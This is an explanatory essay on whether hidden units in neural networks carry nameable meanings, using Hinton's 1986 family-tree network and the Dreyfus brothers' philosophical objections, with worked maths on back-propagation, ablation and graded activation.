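# Can Single Hidden Units in Neural Networks Be Given Meanings? Dreyfus's Objection and the Evidence Since

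## What is a hidden unit, and what did Hinton's units represent?

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections of adjustable strength. Such networks now run image classifiers, translation programs and chatbots. Training adjusts the connections, example by example, until the outputs are right, and nobody writes down the rules the network follows. Some units take in the input, which a person supplies, and others give the output, which a person can check. The units in between are called hidden units, and neither the programmer nor the training examples specify what any of them should represent.

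In 1988, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, gave a mostly negative answer in the journal *Daedalus* to the question of whether anyone can say what a hidden unit stands for. The question also matters in practice because anyone who hopes to check a trained network by looking inside it needs some way to say what its parts represent. The Dreyfuses' example was a small network that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had trained in 1986. It has only 30 hidden units, few enough to go through one group at a time.

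### A network for family relationships

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, drew two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. For example, Colin, the grandson of Christopher and Penelope, corresponds to Alfonso, the grandson of Roberto and Maria. Twelve relationship words link people within a tree: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. A fact has the form person, relationship, person, as in "Colin has-aunt Jennifer". The network receives the first two terms and must produce the third.

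Hinton counted 104 such facts. Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, later gave a figure of 112 for the same two trees. The figures differ because 104 is the number of questions one can ask and 112 is the number of right answers. Eight of the questions have two right answers, because Colin, his sister Charlotte and their two Italian counterparts each have two uncles and two aunts.

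The network has 36 input units, one for each person and one for each relationship. To ask who Colin's aunts are, Hinton set the Colin unit and the has-aunt unit to 1 and every other input to 0. The network also has 24 output units, one for each person, and in the correct answer only the units for Margaret and Jennifer are on. Hinton chose this input scheme because it gives no clue about which properties of people might matter. Colin's input unit is no more like his sister's than it is like Roberto's.

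The 30 hidden units fall into four groups. Six receive connections only from the person inputs, and another six only from the relationship inputs. Both groups feed a central layer of twelve units, which feeds a last group of six. That last group drives the output.

Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that fixes how strongly the sending unit pushes the receiving unit up or down. A unit multiplies each number that reaches it by the weight on that connection and adds up the results. For unit j the total input is

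xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the output of unit i in the layer below and wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from i to j. The unit then passes this total through an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid:

yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

The result, yⱼ, is the unit's activation. The sigmoid maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. Units may also have a bias, which *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) treats as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The bias shifts the amount of input a unit needs before it becomes active.

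Only one of the 24 person inputs is on at a time, so the total input to each of the six person units is just the weight from that one person, plus any bias. The 24 weights into a person unit are therefore a complete list of how it responds to everybody in both families. The weights into a central-layer unit don't provide such a list, because the unit adds up twelve graded activations and responds to combinations of a person with a relationship, of which there are 288.

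### How training sets the weights

Hinton started with small random weights, between −0.3 and +0.3, at which point the answers were worthless. Improving them takes a measure of how wrong they are. Hinton used half the sum of squared differences between each output unit's activation, y, and the value it ought to have, d:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

The sum runs over all the output units and all the training facts. Training by gradient descent means calculating whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower E, then moving each weight a little in the direction that lowers E.

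For the weights that lead straight into the output units this is simple enough. The difficulty lies with the hidden units, because no one has said what their activations should be. Rumelhart and colleagues in fact define hidden units this way, as units whose "actual or desired states are not specified by the task". Back-propagation, the training method that both 1986 papers use, gets round the difficulty by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output backwards. For an output unit, the error changes with its total input at the rate

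∂E/∂xⱼ = (yⱼ − dⱼ) · yⱼ(1 − yⱼ)

where the second factor is the slope of the sigmoid. Multiplying this by yᵢ, the activation of a unit in the layer below, gives the rate for the weight that joins the two. Multiplying it by the weight instead, and adding up over all the units that unit i feeds, gives the rate for unit i's own activation:

∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ (∂E/∂xⱼ) · wⱼᵢ

Unit i now has an error signal although nobody gave it a target, and the same calculation can be repeated for the layer below. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

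Hinton added up these rates over all 100 training facts before changing any weight, and called each round a sweep. To speed up learning, each weight change also included part of the previous change, half of it for the first 20 sweeps and nine tenths after that. A sigmoid unit would need an infinite total input to reach exactly 1, so Hinton accepted an output above 0.8 for a unit that should be on and below 0.2 for one that should be off.

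Before naming the network's units, Hinton had trained it in a way meant to make it easier to interpret. After every change to the weights, he shrank each one by 0.2 per cent. Rumelhart and colleagues, who describe the same simulation, write that they added this weight decay "to make it easier to interpret the weights". A weight that does nothing to reduce the error fades away, while a useful one settles at the size where the pull of the error balances the shrinkage. A weight's final size is therefore a rough guide to its usefulness.

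Hinton noticed that weight decay, which makes individual weights easier to read, sometimes splits a feature between units. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, and two weights of half the size incur a smaller penalty than a single whole one, because (½w)² + (½w)² is only ½w². Two units can therefore develop nearly the same set of weights, each at half strength, where one unit would have been enough.

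After 1,500 sweeps the network answered all 100 training questions correctly. Hinton then tested it on the four questions left out of training. He ran the whole procedure twice, from different random weights. One network got all four right and the other got three, counting an answer as right if the correct output was above 0.5 and every other output was below 0.5. The Nature paper mentions only that the network generalised correctly to the four.

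Eight answers are a small sample, but they are stronger evidence than their number suggests. In training, the person named in a test question had appeared with other people but never with the right answer. A system that matched inputs directly to outputs would therefore be biased against the right answer. The network must have used some regularity that holds across the families as a whole. Its outputs also show a trace of this regularity, since in each of the four test cases it slightly activated the matching person in the other tree.

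### The units that Hinton named

To see what the regularity was, Hinton printed the weights into each of the six person units and looked for patterns. He reported that unit 1 was "primarily concerned with the distinction between English and Italian". Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, and unit 6 encoded their branch of the family. He did the same for the six relationship units and found one that encoded only the sex of the answer, separating words like *mother* and *niece* from words like *father* and *nephew*. He had given the network none of these features. Most of the person units other than unit 1 ignored nationality, so an English person and the matching Italian had very similar patterns of activation, and whatever the weights captured about one family carried over to the other.

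That makes four named units. How large a share of the network they are depends on what one counts.

| Group of hidden units | Number of units | Weights printed in the 1986 paper | Features named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 | Yes | Nationality, generation, branch |
| Relationship | 6 | Yes | Sex of the answer |
| Central | 12 | No | None |
| Last group before the output | 6 | No | None |
| Total | 30 | 12 units | 4 units |

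Hinton named four of the network's 30 hidden units. The paper prints no weights for 18 of them and does not try to interpret them, so they cannot count as failures. He says little about the other eight of the twelve units he displayed, and he gives no sign of having tried and failed to label every unit; his phrase for the nationality unit is "at least one unit". The 1986 experiment therefore does not show whether the unlabelled units can be interpreted. Hinton does describe a unit in the central layer that might come on whenever the first person is old and the relationship calls for two people of the same age, but he is illustrating how such a network could work and does not report finding that unit in the trained one.

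The person units do not encode sex, which Hinton found surprising at first. He suggests this is probably because each of the twelve relationship words already determines the sex of the answer, since a mother or a niece is female no matter whose mother or niece she is. The sex of the person in the question adds no information, so the network did not need a unit for it. Had the list included a word such as *spouse*, Hinton suggests, there would have been more pressure to encode sex, because the sex of one spouse helps to determine the sex of the other. A feature that is obvious to a human reader may therefore be missing from the hidden units because the task does not require it.

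The generation unit raises a different issue because it represents three generations with one activation. After training, a strongly positive total input to the sigmoid puts the generation at one end near 1, a strongly negative total puts the generation at the other end near 0, and a total close to zero puts the middle generation at about 0.5. Six of the twelve people in each tree belong to the middle generation, so the unit is neither clearly on nor clearly off for half the people in the two families.

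Hinton knew that units can be partly active. He preferred to list the people for whom a unit is active rather than say that it *means* "old". Each unit then divides everybody into two sets. In a footnote, he admits that units with intermediate levels of activity make no clean division, because there will be borderline cases, and he calls the talk of clear-cut sets "just a useful idealisation". This report later discusses whether graded activity defeats a semantic reading, which assigns the unit a feature that its activation stands for.

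### Replications and reanalyses

Hinton printed the weights of one trained network, and the Nature paper repeats his description of three person units, so the two publications are a single piece of evidence. Several people have since trained the network again.

Hinton's network probably took far longer to train than the 1,500 sweeps he reported. Melz (1992), in *Developing Microfeatures by Analogy*, ran ordinary back-propagation with Hinton's settings on the full set of facts and needed about 15,000 sweeps on average over four runs. When Melz asked him, Hinton confirmed that the published training times were probably wrong. Blank (1997), in *Learning to See Analogies*, also found a figure much closer to 15,000 than to 1,500. The error does not affect what the units represented.

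Melz's more important result is that, at least in these runs, good performance on new facts depended on weight decay, which also made the weights easier to read. Using a faster variant of back-propagation, Melz trained the network on everything except four facts about the Italian family. Without weight decay, it learned every training fact but got all four of the others wrong. With weight decay, it got three of the four right. Melz also examined the hidden activations with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions along which a set of patterns varies. In the network without decay, the English were loosely separated from the Italians, but there was little order within either family and only a weak likeness between the two, as if the network had memorised each person separately. A network can therefore learn all its training facts with hidden units that show hardly any of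 the structure Hinton described.

The generalisation also has limits. Paccanaro and Hinton concede that the 1986 network had problems when many facts were missing from the training set, and Melz's recovery rates fell as more facts went missing. Varona-Moya and Cobos (2012), in *Analogical Inferences in the Family Trees Task*, objected that the four test items were unsuitable and that Hinton had no control condition to show that the network was carrying anything over from one family to the other. They corrected both faults and repeated the study, and their results support Hinton's conclusion more strongly than his own data did. The effect does not seem limited to family trees. *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dyamics in Neural Networks*, a mathematical study of networks that learn several analogous tasks at once, found that the networks' internal representations commonly reflect the analogy.

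None of this work checks the labels on individual units. Melz looked at directions across the whole layer, and the others were mainly concerned with whether the answers were right. Two informal re-runs posted online do look at single units, and both gave messier results than in 1986. In *Family trees / kinship task*, the six person units encode nationality, generation and branch, but three units separate the English from the Italians, two encode generation in opposite directions, and three distinguish the branches. Two of the units encode both nationality and branch. This re-run used a slightly different tree, a different activation curve, a different error measure and no weight decay, so it is unclear which of these changes spread the features across units. *Learning by back-propagating*, jerryy33's small replication on a code-sharing site, also found units for nationality and noisier ones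 for generation, along with some weights that were hard to interpret. The same features therefore reappear fairly reliably, but they may not be arranged one to a unit.

### Local and distributed representation

The standard terms for the two arrangements are local and distributed representation. *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 book chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, defines a local representation as one that uses one computing element for each thing represented. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many things. The input and output layers of the family-tree network are local, with one unit per person, while the hidden person layer is distributed. The hidden layer represents Colin as a set of six activations, and all six units also help represent the other 23 people.

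A distributed representation can have readable parts, because a representation is local or distributed only with respect to a particular set of things. Unit 1 is part of a distributed representation of Colin, but if it alone tracks nationality, it is a local representation of nationality. In that case, the pattern for Colin is a short description with readable parts, something like English, youngest generation and his branch of the family, plus three numbers that Hinton did not name. Hinton and colleagues call such parts microfeatures. Other distributed schemes have no readable parts. For example, giving each person a random pattern over the six units would distinguish everybody well enough, but no unit would be active for all the old people and only for them. Hinton draws this contrast too. He argues for patterns with meaningful parts because they make the regularities of a domain easy to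 express, and he offers the trained network as evidence that gradient descent can find such patterns.

Still, a network can use its units more efficiently if each one conveys little on its own. Suppose a group of units has to record the position of a dot on a sheet of paper. Assigning one unit to each tiny square would work, but it would take a lot of units. Hinton and colleagues consider a scheme called coarse coding, in which each unit covers a large circle and the circles overlap. A single active unit narrows down the position very little, but the dot must lie where all the active circles intersect, and that region can be minute. They show that accuracy grows in proportion to n·r^(k−1), where n is the number of units, r the radius of each unit's zone and k the number of dimensions. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. Coarse coding fails if too many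 dots are present at once, but where it works, making each unit less precise makes the whole code more accurate because, in their words, "the combination of active units is far more specific".

### Four tests of a semantic reading

Hinton arrived at his labels by looking at a diagram of weights and seeing a pattern. With 24 people and six units this is reasonable, and for nationality it is probably safe. For larger networks, and for disputed cases, one needs to be clearer about what a label claims. A semantic reading of a unit can face four tests:

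1. The unit fires only when the feature is present.
2. The unit fires whenever the feature is present.
3. Changing the unit's activation changes the network's behaviour in the way that the reading predicts.
4. No rival reading fits as well.

Hinton's example of a unit that might be active "iff the agent is male" already contains both of the first two tests, since "iff" means "if and only if". "Fires" here means that the activation passes some level, which one should set before looking at the cases. For a feature with several values, like generation, the natural extension is to ask whether each value has its own range of activation.

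A unit can pass the "only when" test and fail the "whenever" test, as an example in the Nature paper shows. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a second, even smaller network, with just two hidden units, to tell whether a row of six on-or-off inputs reads the same in both directions. Of the 64 possible rows, 8 are symmetrical, and for these both hidden units stay off. For each of the other 56, exactly one of the two comes on and suppresses the output. Suppose someone reads the first hidden unit as an asymmetry detector. It passes the "only when" test because it comes on only for asymmetrical rows. But it fails the "whenever" test because it stays off for half of them. The two units have the same weights with opposite signs, and reversing a row swaps which of them comes on, so each comes on for exactly 28 of the 56.

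The same unit also has a better rival interpretation. It compares the inputs in three mirror-image pairs, with mismatches weighted in the ratio 1:2:4. Because four is more than two plus one, the most heavily weighted pair that fails to match determines whether the unit comes on. The unit comes on when that pair is unequal in one direction and stays off when it is unequal in the other. This reading is exact for all 64 rows, but it is much less natural than "asymmetry", and few people would have guessed it without seeing the weights.

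The first two tests measure only correlation. A unit might track a feature reliably and still have no influence on the output, so the third test requires an intervention. The most common is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces a unit's activation with zero or its average and observes what changes. The published weights of the symmetry network imply that if one hidden unit were held at zero, nothing would suppress the output for that unit's 28 rows, and the network would classify all of them as symmetrical.

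In an early experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed single units from another network, which linked 20 written words to their meanings through 20 intermediate units. The intact network was right 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing any one intermediate unit typically caused a few more errors on several different words, but the network did not lose any word entirely. With a unit missing, it made 140 errors in 10,000 trials, and in 83 of these it produced the exact meaning of another word. These results rule out the idea that each intermediate unit stands for a single word.

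Hinton reports no interventions on the family-tree units. One could ask the network for Colin's aunts, move the nationality unit from its English level to its Italian level while changing nothing else, and see whether the answer shifts from Margaret and Jennifer to their Italian counterparts, Gina and Angela. Weight decay provides some indirect evidence that a unit is useful, since large weights into it would not have survived unless it helped to reduce the error, but this doesn't show what the unit is useful for. Decay also complicates the intervention, because if it has split a feature between two half-strength units, changing one of them will have a weak effect even if the interpretation is correct.

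The fourth test is the hardest to finish because there is no complete list of rival interpretations, and some cannot be distinguished using the 1986 data. Everyone in one tree is English and everyone in the other is Italian, so "English" and "belongs to the first tree" pick out the same twelve people, and the network received no information about England. The relationship unit that Hinton read as representing the sex of the answer could equally represent the gender of the relationship word. Separating these interpretations would require adding a word like *spouse*, which leaves the sex of the answer open, retraining the network, and checking whether the unit still follows the sex of the answer. Correct outputs do not settle such questions either. As Melz points out, a network that names Sophia as Alfonso's sister may have carried the answer over from Charlotte and Colin, or may have learned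 a general rule that a sister is a female of about the same age.

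## What did Dreyfus claim about hidden units?

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus discussed Hinton's network because it bore on a much older dispute about whether intelligent behaviour requires a theory of the world. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, their long essay in the Winter 1988 issue of *Daedalus*, is mostly about that dispute and spends only about two pages on hidden units. In those pages the brothers make at least six claims without separating them. The claims differ a good deal in strength, and Hubert Dreyfus later withdrew one of them.

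### Symbols and theories

Artificial intelligence had two rival programmes from the 1950s onwards. One used computers to manipulate symbols according to rules. The other, led by Frank Rosenblatt, trained networks to recognise patterns. By 1970 the symbolic programme had nearly all the money and posts. Two of its founders, Newell and Simon, set out its central assumption in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975).

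Newell and Simon define a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into expressions. The machine also runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The machine can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the machine can carry out. Any general-purpose computer comes close to fitting this description.

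The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Newell and Simon use "sufficient" to mean that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence, and "necessary" to mean that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They offered this as an empirical law, comparable to the germ theory of disease, and accepted that it might be false.

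A neural network that behaved intelligently, but contained no symbols when someone analysed it, would be a counterexample to Newell and Simon's claim that a physical symbol system is necessary for intelligence. One might reply that the network runs on an ordinary computer, which manipulates symbols. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, does not count such a computer as a physical symbol system, because the programmer gives it training examples instead of rules that relate features of the domain. Newell and Simon's definition, however, is broad enough to include it. The real disagreement is over what the symbols designate. In a simulated network they designate weights and activations. The question is whether anything in the machine also designates features of the domain, such as a person's generation or nationality, and hidden units are the natural place to look.

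The brothers traced the hypothesis to an assumption they found in philosophy from Socrates onwards, that to understand a domain is to have a theory of it. Such a theory relates "objective, context-free elements" to one another by abstract principles. Leibniz hoped to find these elements in what he called an alphabet of human thoughts. The young Wittgenstein held that the world breaks down into atomic facts, and these into simple objects. According to the Dreyfuses, Newell and Simon turned this picture into a research programme, using symbols to represent the elements and a program to represent the principles.

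A chess example from Dreyfus's *Intelligence without representation* (2002) shows what "context-free" means. A beginner learns a numerical value for each type of piece, which is context-free because it holds wherever the piece stands. With experience, the player also learns to recognise a weakened king's side, which is not context-free because nobody can define it precisely in a way that holds for every position.

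The brothers used Heidegger and the later Wittgenstein to argue against the assumption. Wittgenstein came to think that it makes no sense to speak absolutely of the simple parts of a chair, because what counts as a part depends on why one is asking. Heidegger described hammering as a skill that a person exercises among tools, purposes and social roles without needing to represent any of them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that researchers in symbolic AI had run into the same difficulty when they tried to write down common sense as facts and rules. A child who plays with water for several years may just learn how it typically behaves and how to respond, and there may be no theory of water's everyday behavior to learn.

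Hinton's network could have been a problem for this view because it seemed to have discovered generation, nationality and branch of the family unaided. A defender of the older tradition could say that it had worked out the theory of its domain by itself. Dreyfus tries to block that conclusion in the passage on hidden units.

### The six claims

Put one at a time, the claims are these:

1. A network may have hidden units that people can interpret, but it does not need them.
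2. Most of the hidden units in Hinton's network cannot be interpreted semantically at all.
3. A feature in a symbolic representation is either present or absent, while a unit's activation varies with other features too.
4. From some random starting weights, Hinton's network learns its facts without any obvious use of everyday features.
5. Anyone can describe the units of a simple layered network as detectors of "highly abstract features", if they are willing to invent names for them.
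6. Teaching the network one more association would change some of those features, so they are not part of the fixed structure of the domain.

The claim that networks do not need interpretable units comes early in the essay, well before the discussion of Hinton's network, and is the most modest of the six claims. One network that did its job with uninterpretable units would prove it, even if many other networks had interpretable ones. The brothers say that "it can be demonstrated", but they give no demonstration at that point. Melz's network without weight decay comes close to providing one, since it learned its training facts with little visible order in its hidden layer, although it failed on new facts.

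The claim that most units in Hinton's network *cannot* be interpreted is much bolder than the claim that nobody had interpreted most of them. Hinton named only four of the 30 units, which supports the weaker claim. The Dreyfus brothers list no units that they tried and failed to interpret, and they allow that some units correspond "roughly" to features people use.

They support the bolder statement by contrasting a feature that is simply present or absent with a unit whose activity depends on several features. This contrast combines two objections, that activation is graded and that it is mixed, but a unit can have either property without the other. For example, a unit that outputs 0.5 for everybody in the middle generation, whatever their nationality or branch, is graded but not mixed. A unit that is fully on for people who are both English and old, and fully off for everyone else, is mixed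 but not graded.

The graded part does less than the other to distinguish networks from symbol systems. The essay quotes Newell's remark that AI researchers prized computers because they could encode everything into symbols, "even numbers". A symbolic program can therefore record that somebody is 0.5 on a scale of age, but it would not normally let the entry for age change with the person's nationality.

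The claim about random starts has the least support. The brothers report that "calculations using Hinton's model" show that the network sometimes learns without obvious use of everyday features. They do not say how many starting points the calculations covered or how many of these gave unreadable units, so this could have happened once or nearly every time. They also do not say who did the calculations, what would have counted as an obvious use, or whether these networks answered new questions correctly.

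They also objected to the choice of domain. People built the system of family relationships out of categories such as generation and nationality, so a network trained on it is unusually likely to find features that people recognise. This is a fair warning against generalising from Hinton's success to chess or common sense, but it doesn't show that his network lacked those features.

### Features with invented names

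Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that most units cannot be interpreted, but then show that all of them can be in one "very limited sense". They consider a layered network of units that are either on or off. Connections run only forwards, so the current input alone determines which units are on.

A unit in the layer just above the inputs might have three inputs, each 0 or 1 and each with a weight of 1. It comes on when its total input reaches the threshold of 2. There are eight possible input patterns, which can all be listed. The last two columns show the same unit after the third weight has fallen to 0.

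| Input pattern | Total with weights 1, 1, 1 | Unit | Total with weights 1, 1, 0 | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | Off | 0 | Off |
| 001 | 1 | Off | 0 | Off |
| 010 | 1 | Off | 1 | Off |
| 011 | 2 | On | 1 | Off |
| 100 | 1 | Off | 1 | Off |
| 101 | 2 | On | 1 | Off |
| 110 | 2 | On | 2 | On |
| 111 | 3 | On | 2 | On |

With the original weights, the unit comes on for 011, 101, 110 and 111. If we call any of these patterns a dax, the unit is by definition a dax detector, and it passes both the "only when" and "whenever" tests. The Dreyfus brothers would say that being a dax is a highly abstract feature.

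They expected that such a set would almost never have a name already. This set has an ordinary description, "at least two inputs on", only because the example is so small. Thirty binary inputs allow more than a billion patterns, and the shortest way to describe the ones that turn a unit on may be to write out its weights.

The same procedure works for higher layers. Suppose a second unit, also with a threshold of 2, has the weights 1, 1, 0, and a unit in the next layer comes on when the dax detector is on and the second unit is off. This higher unit responds to only two input patterns, 011 and 101. One can name that set as well, and repeat the procedure up to the output.

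In 1992 Dreyfus repeats the construction and extends it to units with graded activations, for which he says one would speak of "the extent to which a higher-order feature is present". This is a concession after the earlier insistence that a feature is either present or not, but it applies only to features invented to fit the unit.

### One more association

An explanation in terms of daxes would not satisfy anyone looking for a theory of a domain. To show why, the brothers imagine training the network on one more input-output pair, which it currently gets wrong. Suppose 011 should leave the unit off, and training corrects the mistake by reducing the third weight from 1 to 0. As the table shows, the unit now responds only to 110 and 111.

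The unit is no longer a dax detector, and what it now detects would need a new name. It has also stopped responding to 101, which was not in the new lesson, because that pattern relied on the same weight as the one in the lesson. The Dreyfus brothers conclude that features which change in this way were never "invariant structural features of the domain" and could not be the basis of a theory.

The example works, but the argument proves less than it seems to. A dax is an exact set of patterns, so adding or removing even one pattern gives a different feature. Defining features this exactly ensures that every unit has one, but it also makes the features very fragile. An ordinary label is less exact and can still apply after small changes. If further training altered the nationality unit's response to one English person out of twelve, most people would still call it a nationality unit, with an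 exception.

The interpretation of the *hidden* units doesn't have to change either. Suppose the output unit has been copying the dax detector, and another hidden unit copies the first input. If the output unit now comes on only when both hidden units are on, the network gives the new answer for 011 and the old answer for the other seven patterns. Both hidden units still detect what they detected before. Back-propagation would usually adjust the weights in every layer, so this outcome may not be typical. But the brothers said that the interpretation of some nodes "would have to be changed", which is too strong a claim about hidden nodes.

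Dreyfus himself found a different fault in the argument and withdrew it in a note to the 1992 introduction because it "begs the question". A network that had really abstracted the theory of its domain would have found the correct features and needed no correction. In the example, if "at least two inputs on" had been the right rule, there would have been no further lesson. The need for a correction shows only that this network had not yet found the right features, and a better-trained one might still find them.

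### What "cannot be interpreted" can mean

If every unit in a simple layered network detects a highly abstract feature, meaning some set of inputs, then the Dreyfuses' phrase about Hinton's network, "cannot be interpreted semantically at all", cannot mean that a unit's activity stands for nothing. It must mean that the unit does not stand for the right kind of thing. The Dreyfuses sometimes treat the right kind as a feature that people recognise and use, and sometimes as a context-free feature fit for a theory.

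The same year, the brothers were more careful in a short commentary on the cognitive scientist Smolensky, who had defended neural networks as models of the mind. They say that a hidden unit at a given level of activity represents the set of all inputs that produce that level, though it is a symbol only "in a very weak sense". They add that one can consider hidden units semantically interpretable without claiming that they pick out context-free features. This is hard to reconcile with the flat statement in *Daedalus*, unless "interpreted semantically" meant something stronger there.

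The weak reading is very weak for a network with sigmoid units, because each of the 24 people may produce a slightly different activation in a given person unit. The set of inputs that produces an exact level of activity may then contain only one person. To give the unit the meaning "English", someone has to decide that a range of levels counts as the same.

The commentary on Smolensky also comes closest to defining a context-free feature, which is roughly the part of the input that determines a unit's activity whatever the rest of the input is. The three-input unit has no such feature when its weights are 1, 1, 1, because each input makes a difference in some pattern. The extra lesson, which was meant to show how unstable the features are, changes the weights to 1, 1, 0 and so gives the unit a context-free feature, because the third input no longer matters.

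Hinton's person units also meet the definition. No relationship input reaches them, so a unit responds to Colin in the same way whether the question is about his aunts or his father. The definition seems too easy to meet because it counts elements of the input. The complaint about Hinton's network was about features such as generation and nationality, which are not elements of its input. A person unit can ignore the relationship completely and still mix nationality with branch of the family.

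Dreyfus and Dreyfus also leave unclear whether their claims concern only single units. They describe researchers as looking for the features that "individual nodes and sets of nodes" represent, and call the results so far "equivocal". Earlier, they credit Rosenblatt with assuming that neither individual nodes nor patterns of nodes picked out fixed features. Their doubts therefore extend to patterns. But their sentence about what cannot be interpreted and their argument from mixed activity are both about individual nodes. They give no separate reason to think that a pattern across several units can't be interpreted, and a pattern can be specific even when none of its units is.

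The construction with invented names works for patterns as well as for single units. "Dax detector on, second unit off" is a pattern over two units, and it stands for the set containing 011 and 101. So a readable pattern would not refute the statement that most nodes are unreadable. It would count against the wider suggestion, that a network need not pick out fixed features of its domain in any form, only if it turned up in network after network, because the brothers said only "need not".

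### How the view changed after 1988

In the 1992 introduction, which Stuart helped to write, Dreyfus changes the test from whether people can recognise the features to whether networks that learn the same task share any. He imagines a network that has learned chess. If it detected the features that masters think about, whatever its starting weights, it would have found the theory that symbolic AI had been looking for. If it reliably detected features that no chess player could recognise, that would be a setback for programmers who hoped to write such features down from their own knowledge of chess, but it would not refute the idea that every domain of intelligent behaviour has a theory. Networks that all learned the same task but had no features in common at any level of abstraction would count against that idea.

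This is a better argument than the one about an extra association, because it does not depend on the network having made a mistake. It also makes the readability of hidden units much less important, since even a network full of unreadable units could support the rationalist tradition if the same features appeared each time. Dreyfus's main evidence that they do not was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud, though he concedes in a note that researchers had found a consistent structure in relations among its patterns of activity.

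In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, published the same year, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) turned to human experts. They suggest that a beginner starts with features and rules, which leave an imprint on how the brain develops. After long practice, however, further experience changes the brain in ways "not describable at a higher level of abstraction". This claim is about the expert brain in general, whereas the earlier one was about most of the units in one small network. The brothers present it as the most plausible of four accounts of expertise, but give no direct evidence from the brain.

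Even so, they allow that a pattern of activity over many neurons can have a meaning people can name. When a chess player judges that the king's side is weak, they write, the player's brain activity probably resembles what was common to its activity in all the earlier cases. They are willing to call this common element the concept "weakness on the king side", a name any strong player would understand. But they doubt that one can break it down into simpler features, and they think models that give each concept its own artificial neuron offer "little hope of acquiring expertise".

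By 2002 Hubert Dreyfus was writing about representation in general, and argued that learning and skilful action do not require "semantically interpretable brain representations". He used feed-forward networks as an illustration. Training changes their connection strengths, and the network can then respond based on past examples without storing or retrieving any of them. This is close to the modest claim of 1988, that a network does not need interpretable units. It does not show that a skilled network or brain has none, since a system may have parts it does not need.

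Dreyfus does offer a kind of interpretation of the hidden units in this article. He suggests that in a more brain-like network they would already be in some state of activity when an input arrived, and that this state "might be said to correspond to" an expert's expectations and perspective. He then describes Walter Freeman's theory that a brain's activity settles into stable states, called attractors, which learning has shaped. He says an attractor is a representation only in the very weak sense that it incorporates past experience and leads to action based on that experience. In both cases he gives a meaning to the state of a whole system and declines to divide it into features.

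### What the Dreyfuses did not claim

In their 1988 essay, the Dreyfus brothers wrote that network modelling "may simply be getting a deserved chance to fail", as symbolic AI had. Their main worry was generalisation. A network has to treat new inputs as the same type as old ones, but any two things are alike in countless ways, and a network might generalise from a similarity that no person would care about. If designers prevent this by restricting what the network can learn, they argue, the intelligence is the designers' own and will not carry over to other contexts.

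In 1992 Dreyfus and Dreyfus illustrated the worry with a story about an army network that learned to tell photographs of a forest with tanks from those without. It failed on new photographs, and someone eventually noticed that the original tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one. Dreyfus tells this as fact in the book, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus call it a "legend" in their article. Whether or not the story is true, it explains the failure by saying that the network had learned to detect shadows. That explanation gives a meaning to what the whole network detects, and people reached it by looking at the network's mistakes, not its units.

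In their commentary on Smolensky, they accepted that a network's behaviour can be described completely and precisely in mathematical terms. They denied only that such a description must refer to symbols standing for context-free features. They also did not think that people are simply large neural networks. If Heidegger and Wittgenstein were right, they wrote, human beings are "much more holistic than neural nets", and a machine that generalised as people do might need a humanlike body, with similar needs and emotions.

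Finally, they did not say that Hinton's network had refuted the physical symbol system hypothesis. They concluded in 1988 only that if multilayered networks fulfil their promise, researchers will have to give up the conviction that intelligent behaviour requires a formal theory in the mind. For that to follow, networks must behave intelligently in everyday domains without containing a theory. Hinton's network answers a hundred or so questions about two families, so it cannot show that networks behave intelligently in everyday domains, however hard its units are to interpret.

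## Does mixed, graded activity rule out a semantic reading?

Graded activity does not prevent a semantic reading of a unit. When a unit's activity mixes features, the unit may be unreadable on its own, but the same features can still be readable in the combined activity of several units. Dreyfus and Dreyfus treated graded and mixed activity as a single obstacle.

### Activity in degrees

One smoothly varying quantity can represent another. The height of the mercury in a thermometer represents the temperature, at 18.5 degrees as well as at 18. Hinton's generation unit is a coarser example, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation.

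Degrees can also express how probable something is, even if the thing itself either happens or doesn't. Suppose a unit has to forecast rain from two on-or-off inputs, dark cloud and falling air pressure. Half of all days are wet. Each sign appears on 80 per cent of wet days and 20 per cent of dry days, and among days of either kind the two signs are independent. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds on rain is then a simple sum:

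ln(odds on rain) = ln(prior odds) + Σ ln[P(signᵢ | wet) / P(signᵢ | dry)]

The prior odds of rain are even. Each sign multiplies them by 4 if present and divides them by 4 if absent. With both signs, rain is 16 times as likely as not, a probability of 0.94. With one sign the probability is 0.5, and with neither it is 0.06. A sigmoid unit with a weight of 2.77 on each input and a bias of −2.77 has these same activations, because 2.77 is the natural logarithm of 16 and the sigmoid function converts log odds into a probability.

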